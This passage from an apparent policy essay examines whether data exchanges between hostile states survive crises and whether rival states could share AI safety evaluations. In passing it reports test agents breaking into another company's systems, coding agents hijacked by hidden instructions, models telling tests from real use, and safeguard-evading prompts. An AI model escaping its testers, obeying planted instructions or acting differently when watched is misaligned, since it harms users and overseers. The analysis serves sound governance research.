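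The Black Sea fits less well with the expectation that cooperation fails as hostility increases. Ukraine and Russia are at war, but both still belong to the commission that protects the sea from pollution. At its 47th meeting, in October 2026, Ukraine prevented Russia from taking the chair and raised the possibility of ending its participation, according to BlackSeaNews' *Україна не допустила передачі головування Росії у Чорноморській комісії*. Ukraine may have stayed partly because leaving would have let Russia act more freely. The meetings have continued, but that is not evidence that the two countries are exchanging usable data.

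### China's river data in 2017

China sends India readings from the Brahmaputra and the Sutlej, which both rise in Tibet. The agreements in force in 2017 required it to do so from 15 May to 15 October each year. India received no readings that season, according to Deccan Herald.

China's official explanation was that floods had damaged the measuring stations and that it was also upgrading them, according to JURIST's *India officials* (2017). But in a BBC report reposted by the Central Tibetan Administration, an official in Bangladesh, further down the Brahmaputra, said that China had sent Bangladesh readings from three stations in Tibet throughout that monsoon. China's explanation could still be true if India's data came from different stations, but the simpler conclusion is that China could measure the river and chose not to share the data with India.

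The data stopped before the Doklam standoff began, as Geopolitical Monitor points out, although many people linked the two. Indian and Chinese troops confronted each other on Doklam, a plateau claimed by both China and Bhutan, for ten weeks from mid-June, but the first readings had been due a month earlier. The Chinese newspaper Global Times promoted an expert's view that India would have to withdraw before the data resumed. China was already angry about other matters, including a visit by the Dalai Lama to a border region that it claims, but it never officially named any of them as the reason, so if it withheld the data to put pressure on India, India had to guess what it wanted.

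In March 2018 China agreed to resume sharing hydrological data with India, citing a "humanitarian spirit" and a wish to develop relations, according to Firstpost's *China to resume sharing hydrological data with India on Brahmaputra, Sutlej rivers*. Dialogue Earth's *China resumes sharing Brahmaputra water flow data with India* reported that sharing restarted on 15 May. India had missed one season of data.

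China's vagueness may have made it easier to resume sharing data. A government that blames its equipment can later say the equipment has been repaired, without admitting that it gave way or that there was a dispute. India, however, made a public demand of Pakistan, so restoring the Indus data without a visible concession would look like a defeat. But relations between India and China were also improving in early 2018, and that alone might have been enough to restore the data.

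### The exchanges that nobody remembers

Scholars mostly study exchanges that lasted, so any list of conditions for survival may suffer from selection bias. Suppose hostile states started 100 technical exchanges, 80 with a narrow scope and 20 with a broad one, and a quarter of each group lasted. Scope would have made no difference to survival, yet 20 of the 25 survivors (80%) would be narrow. Anyone who studied only the survivors might conclude that narrowness had protected them. Studying the failures as well would correct this, because 60 of the 75 (also 80%) would be narrow.

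Between 1990 and 2007, India and Pakistan reopened a military hotline and signed agreements or declarations on military exercises, airspace, chemical weapons, missile tests and nuclear accidents. Most were about as narrow as the agreement on nuclear sites, yet Akhtar and Neog describe that agreement as the only instrument between the two countries "that has been unfailingly implemented". The 1992 chemical weapons declaration fared badly, because India disclosed five years later that it had a stockpile. If we examined only the nuclear lists, the most successful of these arrangements, we would learn little about what the others lacked.

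Including the exchanges that stopped only partly solves the problem. The Indus treaty and the Helsinki Commission are well-known failures because they had worked for decades before they failed. They can help explain why old arrangements break down, but not why so many new ones may never take hold. Governments also tend to choose easy subjects for cooperation, so a high survival rate might only mean that they avoided contentious ones.

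### What the river statistics show

One remedy is to count as many events as possible, including conflicts. Basins at Risk, a project led by the geographer Aaron Wolf, did this for shared rivers. *International waters* (Wolf, Yoffe and Giordano, 2003) covers 1,831 events from 1948 to 1999 in which states cooperated or clashed over water. The researchers drew heavily on news reports and existing international event databases, and scored each event from −7, for a formal war over water, to +7, for states uniting voluntarily.

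One study of relations between states over water classified 1,228 events (67%) as cooperative, 507 (28%) as conflictive and 96 (5%) as neutral. It found no formal war over water. Only 37 disputes involved violence, and 30 of those were between Israel and one of its neighbours. During the period studied, states signed 157 treaties on water.

These figures are good evidence against the popular prediction that water shortages will commonly lead to war, but much weaker evidence that technical cooperation survives hostility. Almost two-thirds of the events were only verbal, and the figures include friendly pairs of states as well as hostile ones. News reports also tend to miss routine work, so thirty years of sending monthly river readings may not be recorded as a single event, even though a minister's speech about sending them would be.

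In a companion paper, *Conflict and cooperation over international freshwater resources* (2003), the same researchers tested which features of a basin were associated with conflict. Unfriendly overall relations between countries correlated with conflict over water but explained only a small part of the variation. The most promising indicators involved rapid change, such as a large new dam, and treaties seemed to soften the effects of such change.

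The weak correlation between water relations and general hostility is roughly what one would expect if water were partly insulated from politics. It could also result from poor measurement, since noisy scores for water relations would correlate weakly with almost everything.

Later researchers looked more directly at treaties and commissions. Hensel, Mitchell and Sowers (2006), in *Conflict management of riparian disputes*, studied disputes over rivers in the Americas, Western Europe and the Middle East from 1900 to 2001. States that had treaties or institutions for the river were less likely to threaten or use military force. Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, studied pairs of states that shared rivers between 1950 and 2000 and scored their treaties on provisions for monitoring, enforcement, dispute settlement and a joint organisation. Water scarcity was associated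 with a higher risk of military conflict, but treaties with more of these provisions offset some of that risk.

Both results are encouraging, but neither shows that the treaties caused the peace. Two governments that can agree to set up a commission may already get on better than two that can't, so the peace may come from earlier goodwill rather than the commission. Conversely, governments may create strong commissions on the rivers where they expect the most trouble, which could make an effective commission look useless. Researchers can control for trade, alliances and forms of government, but they have no direct measure of how willing two governments were to cooperate beforehand.

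These studies also measure military conflict, which is the wrong outcome for this purpose. The Indus treaty provides for monitoring, a commission and dispute settlement, so it would score well on most of Tir and Stinnett's features. But India and Pakistan could stop exchanging data without fighting, and these studies would not record it. A better study would list technical exchanges between hostile states, including short-lived ones, note their features before each crisis, and check what information arrived each month.

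### Conditions for survival

Without such a study, the evidence for each condition below comes from a few well-known cases, so none is firmly established. Mutual dependence has the best support because it helps explain why Norway kept the cod commission while pausing the Arctic Council, but that comparison covers only one country and one crisis.

| Condition | Cases for | Cases against | Support |
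|---|---|---|---|
| Each side would lose something it values | The Barents fishery continued; the Arctic and Baltic work, which could go on without Russia, was cut back | India sent Pakistan river data for decades although it had little to lose by stopping | Moderate |
| Stopping would give little leverage over the rival | Nuclear lists; Mediterranean pollution monitoring | The Arctic and Baltic pauses, which were largely protests | Limited |
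| Both sides hand over information at the same time | Nuclear lists | No clear case, but there is only one pair of states to judge by | Suggestive |
| Narrow scope | Nuclear lists; Barents fishery | China's river data; the 1989 flood agreement | Weak |
| Fixed timetable | Nuclear and prisoner lists | Indus monthly data; China's flood-season data | Weak on its own |
| Neutral host or outside organisation | UNEP in the Mediterranean; the Istanbul fisheries meeting | ICES suspended Russia; the World Bank's role did not keep the Indus data flowing | Mixed |

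## What hostile neighbours have in common on AI: shared risks and expert networks

Norway and Russia need each other's help to manage the cod that live in both countries' waters. Hostile neighbours share no such resource in AI, so their common interest would have to come mainly from harms that neither can keep out alone.

### Harms that cross borders

AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. Many operate online, so the harm they cause can easily cross borders, as an article in Just Security points out. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 scientists and other experts, studied the break-in and concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure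 could spread across national boundaries. The incident shows that agents can escape the organisation testing them, but not that they would damage a hostile neighbour, since both companies are based in the United States.

Neighbours also share weaknesses because they use much of the same software. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described how an advanced model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program used worldwide. It also cited tests in which attackers hijacked popular AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents or code the agents read. The same attack could affect programmers in Lahore and Delhi if they use the same agent.

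But a shared weakness does not always create a shared interest. No Mediterranean government gains by leaving mercury in the water. But an intelligence agency that finds a flaw in software its enemy uses may prefer to exploit it, even though its own country then stays vulnerable too.

Military systems could also cause harm across a border by misreading events. Software in one country might mistake a neighbour's exercise for preparations to attack, and officers might act on the mistake. Neighbours would have less time than distant rivals to discover the error, because missiles and aircraft have less far to travel. Both countries would suffer from the fighting, so each has a reason to want the other's software to work. However, neither is likely to reveal how its own software fails, because an enemy could use that knowledge to deceive it. The UN panel cannot help much, since the General Assembly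 limited its work to non-military AI.

The closest parallel to pollution is a fault in a model that both countries use. If clinics in both countries rely on the same chatbot and it recommends a dangerous dose, patients in both suffer and neither government gains by keeping quiet. But the fault comes from a company in a third country, and each government can complain to that company separately, so they could benefit from each other's tests without depending on them.

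### Where the comparison with a sea fails

Norway cannot stop cod from swimming to Russia, but a government can block a foreign AI service or switch to another supplier. Distance also matters much less for AI than for water. A runaway AI agent on another continent can reach a country's computers as easily as one next door, so most neighbours have no special reason to work with each other on this danger. A worldwide arrangement might be more suitable. Two enemies could join it without dealing directly with each other, much as Turkey and Cyprus both send pollution data to Athens.

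Neighbours also cannot sample each other's AI as they can sample water. Pakistani engineers can measure the Chenab when it reaches them, but they have no way to measure an AI system inside an Indian ministry. They could test a model that an Indian company offers to the public, and could examine it quite thoroughly if it were "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the numbers that determine its behaviour. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that testers should evaluate the whole system in use, including its tools, surroundings and users, most of which a neighbour can't see.

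The third difference is that the rival states are competing for strength in AI. A better estimate of the cod stock does not help either navy, but a test of an AI system may reveal how strong a rival is. Bucknall and colleagues point out that safety research can also make a system more useful. A government may want its enemy's AI to be reliable enough to avoid starting a war by accident, but still too unreliable to help the enemy win.

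### Neighbours that use models made elsewhere

This rivalry is less of an obstacle for states that mostly use other countries' models. In 2025, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to figures cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. For most hostile neighbours, the most capable models therefore come from abroad.

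A state that builds advanced models has to protect its training methods, its models' weights and any abilities it has not announced. A state that uses models built elsewhere mainly has to protect details of deployment, such as which ministry uses a model, what data it enters and which decisions depend on the answers. An Indian laboratory could publish tests of an American chatbot without revealing any of this. The difference between the two kinds of state is one of degree, because India and South Korea also have projects to build open-weight models.

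India and Pakistan have the clearest common interest in testing. Hindi and Urdu speakers can understand each other in everyday speech, and people on both sides of the border speak Punjabi, although they write it in different scripts. The panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. A safeguard that works in English might therefore fail in Punjabi, and a laboratory in either country could discover the failure.

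The panel gives an example from another troubled border, between Eritrea and Ethiopia, which fought a war from 1998 to 2000. People in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya, and translation software has turned a Tigrinya statement about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. A shared list of such errors would help hospitals in both countries without giving either army useful information.

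Some test material is riskier to share. A question in Punjabi that gets round a chatbot's safeguards is useful to testers, but also to anyone who wants the forbidden answer. Laboratories could tell each other the subject of the question and how often the safeguards failed, and send the exact wording only to the chatbot's developer, but that would make the result harder for the other laboratory to check.

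Each country could write its own tests, so it would lose little if this exchange stopped, and neither could put much pressure on the other by stopping it. Under the break-off condition, the exchange is therefore more like the India–Pakistan nuclear lists than the Barents fishery. It might last because neither government would gain much by ending it, but one that wanted to protest could end it with little loss to itself.

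The two Koreas share a language too, but North Korea lets very few of its people use the global internet, so faults in a foreign chatbot would affect far more people in the South. South Korea also builds AI and has technical secrets to protect. The two states' most obvious common interests are avoiding a misread military warning and keeping a cyber incident from getting out of control. Cooperating on either would require sharing much more sensitive information than a list of translation errors.

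Israel and Iran share no border, but they fought each other directly in June 2025. Their main languages, Hebrew and Persian, are unrelated, so they would gain little from tests in a shared language. The danger they most clearly have in common is again military.

### Whether AI safety has an epistemic community

Haas defines an epistemic community as a group whose members share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. AI safety researchers agree most clearly about the dangers of AI.

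In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 documents from American and Chinese governments and companies. They labelled passages by the risk each one discussed, then graded how far the two countries' views overlapped. The overlap was at least moderate for every major risk except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from an executive order that the United States has since rescinded. What governments and companies publish may also differ from what their experts believe.

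The International Dialogues on AI Safety provide more direct evidence about experts. At these unofficial meetings, Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on joint statements. One, issued in Beijing, set out "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and deceiving regulators. This comes close to Haas's idea, because the scientists agreed on both a danger and a policy. But people who attend such meetings probably already take the danger seriously, so their views may not be typical of the field.

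More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. They are much less certain about progress up to 2030, which they think could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

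Experts also disagreed about extreme risks in the 2024 interim version, according to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. They can still form an epistemic community, just as scientists can agree that a pollutant is harmful while disagreeing about how much of it there will be in ten years. The rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* also require the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree, so some disagreement in the text is a sign that the process is working.

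Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint about the UN panel in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They argue that the panel smoothed over differences by presenting a broad consensus that no member had to endorse in full. If they are right, the panel's report is weak evidence of how much its members agree.

The lack of common standards of proof is a more serious problem than disagreement about forecasts. Chemists in Haifa and Alexandria can measure mercury in the same kind of fish by the same method and compare their figures. An AI model's score, however, may depend on which tools the testers gave it, whether it had memorised the answers and whether it recognised the test. If laboratories in India and Pakistan got different results, they would have no agreed way to decide which was right.

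The two big expert groups also lack the policy aim that Haas's definition requires. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the UN panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This probably makes it easier for rival governments to support them. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is closer to a common programme, covering the control of highly capable systems, monitoring and incident response. However, agreeing on these topics does not commit anyone to a law.

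These groups share many members. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and helped to start the International Dialogues. Two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel. Two other advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and started the Dialogues with Bengio and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell. These experts appear to be forming a community, but their overlapping memberships make agreement between the groups weaker evidence than it seems.

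### Experts' access to governments

Experts also need access to governments, but the AI bodies seldom include people from both of two hostile neighbours, let alone people with influence in both governments.

| State | UN scientific panel, 2026 | Safety Report's advisory panel, 2026 | Network of AI safety institutes at its founding, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pakistan | Yes | No | No |
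| Israel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iran | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| North Korea | No | No | No |

The network's founding members were the European Union and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most were friendly with one another before they joined, so the network's survival would be weak evidence that hostile neighbours can cooperate. Of the three bodies, only the UN panel brought India together with Pakistan, or Israel with Iran.

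Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, as the Mediterranean scientists did. Their access to government probably varies a great deal, judging by the affiliations listed in the panel's *Panel Members*. The Indian member heads a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, while the Pakistani member is the chief AI officer of PATH, an international health organisation. The Israeli member teaches at Ben-Gurion University, but the Iranian member works at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and has no obvious route to ministers in Tehran.

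A member with better access may be less acceptable to an enemy. The Russian member chairs his country's AI ethics commission and works for Sberbank, a state-owned bank. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine abstained and expressed "serious reservations" about his links to Russian institutions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). It is reasonable to see such links as a source of influence, as Haas would have, or as a possible conflict of interest, as Ukraine did.

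The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, but the United States voted against and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United States is also missing from the list of governments that nominated advisers for the 2026 Safety Report, although Bucknall and colleagues include it among the 30 countries behind the interim version two years earlier. American scientists still worked on both the panel and the report, so the expert network has lasted better than the US government's support for it.

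Joint research is further evidence of a network, but only between two distant rivals, the United States and China. Bucknall and colleagues show that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and was still ahead in the latest year they counted. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their figures end before most of the current expert groups existed. Most American papers on AI safety had no foreign co-authors. Co-writing a paper is also only limited evidence of shared policy aims, since two people can improve a method of testing models while disagreeing about what governments should do with the results.

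### How much the companies know

Marine scientists could sample the sea themselves, but companies hold much of the equivalent knowledge about AI. The private sector produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A computer scientist in Islamabad can question a commercial chatbot but can't examine its internal workings unless the company allows it.

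Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN panel also relied heavily on evidence from companies and groups close to them, even though it had criticised those companies for assessing their own products. The evidence may still be sound, but a suspicious government would have an excuse to reject it.

The Mediterranean network also began with poor data and few laboratories, but UNEP paid for equipment and training in the countries that lacked them. AI experts could gain independence as governments set up their own testing bodies, which the UN panel recommends considering, and they can already examine open-weight models without a company's permission. But the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) are supporting a group that reviews research, which will not by itself give Pakistan a laboratory.

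A community seems to be forming among researchers in Western countries and China, but there is very little evidence of one between hostile neighbours. India and Pakistan each have a scientist on the same UN panel, but neither has yet had to persuade a government to continue an exchange it wanted to stop.

### How export controls limit exchange

Even experts who agree may not be free to share what they know. Bucknall and colleagues write that American academics may have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult a government list of controlled items. On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its own export control list.

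China's draft revision of its export controls would ban exports of the core technologies behind large models trained on key sensitive national data. It would do the same for AI agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Other technologies on the list would be restricted, so exporters could still send them abroad if they followed the rules. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reported that the revision is not directed at any particular country.

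China's draft export controls would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This leaves considerable room for scientific exchange. A Chinese researcher could discuss a published safety test with anyone at a meeting in Singapore. An unpublished method might need permission if it involved one of the listed technologies, and some transfers have required advance registration since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

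The exemption gives researchers a reason to publish first and share afterwards. That works well for a list of translation errors, but badly for a new way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, because testers would want as few people as possible to know about it.

The Chinese draft also distinguishes transferring technology from providing access to a service, so a laboratory in Pakistan could probably keep testing a Chinese chatbot over the internet. American rules have sometimes restricted users more. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 an export-control directive from the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic, an American AI company, to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. If Indian and Pakistani laboratories had been comparing tests of either model, the directive would have stopped their work, even if both their governments had wanted it to continue.

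## Whether AI safety evaluation can be kept apart from rivalry

Indian and Pakistani laboratories could compare an American chatbot's mistakes in Punjabi without learning much about each other's armed forces. Comparing tests of whether a model can help someone break into a power station would be much harder, because a model that does well on such a test is both dangerous and useful to an army. AI safety evaluation includes both kinds of test, and a government might share the first kind while keeping the second secret.

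### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks to a state that cooperates with a rival on technical AI safety. First, the work could advance AI abilities everywhere, including harmful ones. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make them safer, but this also makes them perform better. Second, the work could help the rival more than the state itself, which matters most to the state that is ahead. Third, cooperation can expose secrets about other sensitive technology. Estimating how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Fourth, cooperation can give the rival opportunities for sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

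They then look for these risks in four areas of work. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure is the hardware and software researchers use for safety work, and evaluations are tests of AI systems.

| Risk | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
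|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing abilities worldwide | Unlikely, though some methods may uncover unknown properties | Very unlikely if they record existing practice | Possible, since general tools also help ordinary AI development | Mostly indirect, if developers compete for a high score |
| Helping the rival more | Avoidable if checks cover only what both sides know | Minimal | Limited, since both sides can use a shared system and watch its use | Serious for methods that draw out a model's best performance |
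| Exposing secrets | Inspectors may learn about chips or security systems | Avoidable on less sensitive subjects | Possible if it builds on national systems | High for cyberattack tests, low for tests of bias |
| Giving openings for sabotage | Hidden backdoors that let a state fake compliance | No direct access, but states may bend standards to suit themselves | Backdoors and misuse of computing power | Joint tests may give access to models and test systems |

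Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification is easier partly because the parties can decide beforehand what they will learn. If a developer claims to have trained a model on a particular dataset, verification can confirm or refute the claim without revealing anything more. An evaluation is more open-ended. Testers try to find out what the model can do, and if a rival is taking part, it may learn of an ability the developer did not know about.

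Evaluators also need "elicitation" techniques, which get the best performance out of a model. A model that fails a dangerous task at the first attempt may succeed with better instructions, and a criminal would look for those instructions. But the same techniques can improve the rival's models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" significantly improved performance on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products.

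A good test for a dangerous capability can also help someone who wants to build a model with that capability. A state secretly trying to build a model for cyberattacks could run the test after every change and keep the changes that raised the score.

Bucknall and colleagues nevertheless say that their ranking is no reason to avoid cooperating on evaluations. The risk depends largely on the subject and form of the work. Rivals could test models for false or biased content without revealing much about national security, and writing test questions together carries limited risk. They could also study problems with the tests themselves, such as models scoring well because they saw the answers during training. Cooperation could also bring considerable benefits, since governments that use compatible methods can build on each other's results, and testing in many languages requires people who know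 those languages.

The ranking is a judgement based on how the technology works, not on a record of rivals trying each kind of cooperation. It also covers broad areas that each contain very different activities. An inspector inside a foreign data centre, whose work counts as verification, might learn far more than a laboratory that compares biased answers.

### Four steps of exposure

Two states could share evaluations to very different degrees. The four steps below are arranged by how much each side would expose.

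| Step | What each side reveals | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Publish methods | Which dangers it tests for and how | Elicitation techniques; a target for a state that wants the dangerous ability |
| Run the same tests separately and compare | Its results and the quality of its testing | Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards |
| Jointly test an open model made elsewhere | How its staff work and what they try next | Unpublished techniques; access to test computers |
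| Test each other's models | What its own models can and cannot do | Unannounced abilities, weaknesses and possibly the models themselves |

Publishing methods is the easiest step to protect from a political quarrel because neither side has to deal with the other. A laboratory in Karachi can use a method published in Bengaluru whatever the state of relations between India and Pakistan. But anyone can read published methods, so publication suits tests for translation errors much better than tests of whether a model helps with weapons.

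To compare tests they run separately, the two laboratories have to agree on the prompts, the model's settings and the rules for marking answers. Choosing an open-weight model would help, because each laboratory can download and keep it. A company can change an online chatbot without telling its users, so laboratories that tested the same chatbot in different weeks might have tested different systems.

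These first two steps are coordination, while joint testing is collaboration. Testing an open model made in a third country avoids exposing either state's own model, but the testers would still watch each other work. Much of their skill lies in deciding what to try after a model refuses, which a written method may leave out. Shared software could also contain malicious code. Publishing the software's source code for inspection, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest for verification tools, would reduce this risk.

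In the last step, each state lets its rival test its models. Even if the testers can only send prompts, they may find weaknesses that their own armed forces could exploit. If they receive a model's weights, they may be able to copy it. A government cannot take back a model that its rival has copied, whereas India could stop sending river data after a quarrel. The last step is therefore risky even when relations are good, because a government has to consider who will hold power in the other country in ten years.

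### When two laboratories get different results

Suppose two hostile neighbours, A and B, try the second step. Each country's laboratory draws 500 prompts at random from the same large pool and runs them on the same open model. A finds that the safeguards fail on 30 prompts (6%), and B finds 45 failures (9%). B's government suspects that A is hiding failures.

Chance alone could produce this gap. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true difference, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. For these results it is

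$$0.09-0.06 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times0.94}{500}+\frac{0.09\times0.91}{500}} = 0.03 \pm 0.0326$$

The interval therefore runs from about −0.3 to 6.3 percentage points. Because it includes zero, the laboratories could have found these failure rates even if their methods were identical and both were honest, so the gap alone is not evidence of bad faith.

It is not evidence of good faith either, because A would have reported the same 6% if it had also found 45 failures and deleted 15 of them.

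Testing more prompts would help to settle whether the difference was due to chance. With 2,000 prompts each and the same failure rates, the interval would run from about 1.4 to 4.6 points, making chance an unlikely explanation. But the laboratories might still have marked borderline answers differently or used different settings, so B would need to rule out both possibilities before accusing A of cheating.

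An easier improvement would be for both laboratories to run the same 500 prompts and compare the results one by one. Suppose both recorded 28 of the same failures, leaving 2 that only A recorded and 17 that only B recorded. If each of those 19 disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. The laboratories could then look at the 19 answers together to find out why they had marked them differently. They would disclose little to each other, because both would already have the prompts and the model.

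A and B could also repeat each other's tests if both kept the model, the settings and the answers. Pakistan has no comparable way to check what India tells it about the rivers now that the routine readings have stopped.

### What joint tests have found

Most experience of joint testing comes from friendly governments. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined three exercises published by the international network of AI safety institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. The network then ran exercises on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025 and on AI agents in July 2025.

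According to Bucknall and colleagues, the pilot used testing software that two of the members had developed, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore. Friendly governments can accept a partner's software fairly easily, but a hostile neighbour would want to inspect the code first.

In the language tests, the institutes checked whether a model's safeguards held in different languages. They also compared human markers with an AI judge, which matters because human marking is slow and requires people who speak each language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the model confused Malay and Cantonese with similar languages. Indian and Pakistani laboratories might have the same problem with Hindi and Urdu.

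The agent tests covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. For the fraud and leak tests, the institutes used two models as agents and two others as judges, across nine languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that human markers also assessed the agents' behaviour but could refer to the AI judges' verdicts. This may have made them agree with the AI judges more often than they would have independently. Laboratories in hostile states would need to mark the answers before seeing anyone else's verdict, or each could accuse the other of following a biased judge.

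The institutes were mainly trying to improve their methods, so they did not treat the models' scores as the main result. This approach is promising for rivals because a finding that an AI judge misreads Malay, for example, embarrasses nobody and does not show which country has the strongest AI.

However, the exercises provide almost no evidence about hostility. The language and agent papers list the same nine participants, which are all the network's founding members except the United States. Japan and South Korea come closest to being hostile neighbours because both claim a small group of islands, but both are allies of the United States.

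Participation was uneven even among friendly states. Only three network members ran the cybersecurity tests of agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no published exercise after July 2025, although the network may have continued testing in private. Such a gap can occur without a political crisis, so an interruption in a future exchange between rivals would not necessarily be caused by their rivalry.

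### What the United States and China have said

The United States and China have talked about exchanging testing practice but have not announced doing so. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, also quoted Bessent as saying it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead.

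The governments' statements after the September summit were vaguer about what their new dialogue would cover. According to ChinaTechNews, both said it would "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither mentioned testing. On 10 November, before another summit in Shenzhen, Bessent went further and said the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) makes clear that this was an expectation, whereas the two sides had already agreed to set up a channel for serious incidents.

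Chinese officials have sounded willing but have been less specific about testing. In October, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson as saying a month earlier that China wanted to continue exchanges with the United States through the AI dialogue, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide.

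The AI talks between China and the United States are poorly protected from disputes over trade. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that the two governments had, for the first time, held an AI dialogue as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials in the same consultations discussed tariff cuts and extending a trade arrangement. This may have made the AI dialogue easier to start, because the officials were already meeting. But it also makes it easier for a government that is unhappy about tariffs to cancel the AI discussion along with everything else.

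The talks have withstood one modest test. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The two presidents still met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI, and that competition would not affect this agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This suggests that the two governments can discuss AI risks while in dispute over chips. It does not show whether an exchange of test results would survive such a dispute, because no such exchange existed.

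### Nuclear locks and what they gave away

The United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links with the Soviet Union, an example that can help identify which safety methods rivals can share. An early link was essentially a coded lock that stopped anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. American officials could describe the lock without explaining how to build a better bomb.

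Bucknall and colleagues draw their account of this episode from *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), an article by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. On this account, cooperation was possible because both countries clearly stood to benefit from preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

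For AI, the second condition raises the practical question of how much the recipient would need to know about the protected system to use the safety method. Some methods require almost no such knowledge. One army could advise another to require two officers' approval before an AI agent changes a radar's settings, and neither would have to describe its radar or its agent.

Other methods depend much more on the system being tested. Researchers can explain in general terms how they look for signs of deception in a model's internal calculations. But to help a rival apply the method to a particular model, they might need to see that model or reveal what they had learned from their own. Elicitation techniques are even harder to share, because they draw better performance out of a model, and explaining one gives the rival that improvement.

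Nuclear locks are therefore most comparable to simple safeguards, and are a poor parallel for tests of a model's most dangerous abilities. Even for safeguards, the parallel is imperfect. A government that trusts its locks may be willing to send weapons to more places, and a commander who trusts an AI system may use it for more tasks. A rival could reasonably prefer to face an enemy whose AI was slightly unreliable, provided the faults were unlikely to start a war.

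Siddiqui and colleagues cite Cold War cooperation on nuclear safety as evidence that rivals can work together on strategic technology, and say that such cooperation typically begins with sustained dialogue. They may be right about how it begins, but a single transfer like this one cannot show what would keep two laboratories exchanging results for twenty years.

### Why a danger test measures strength

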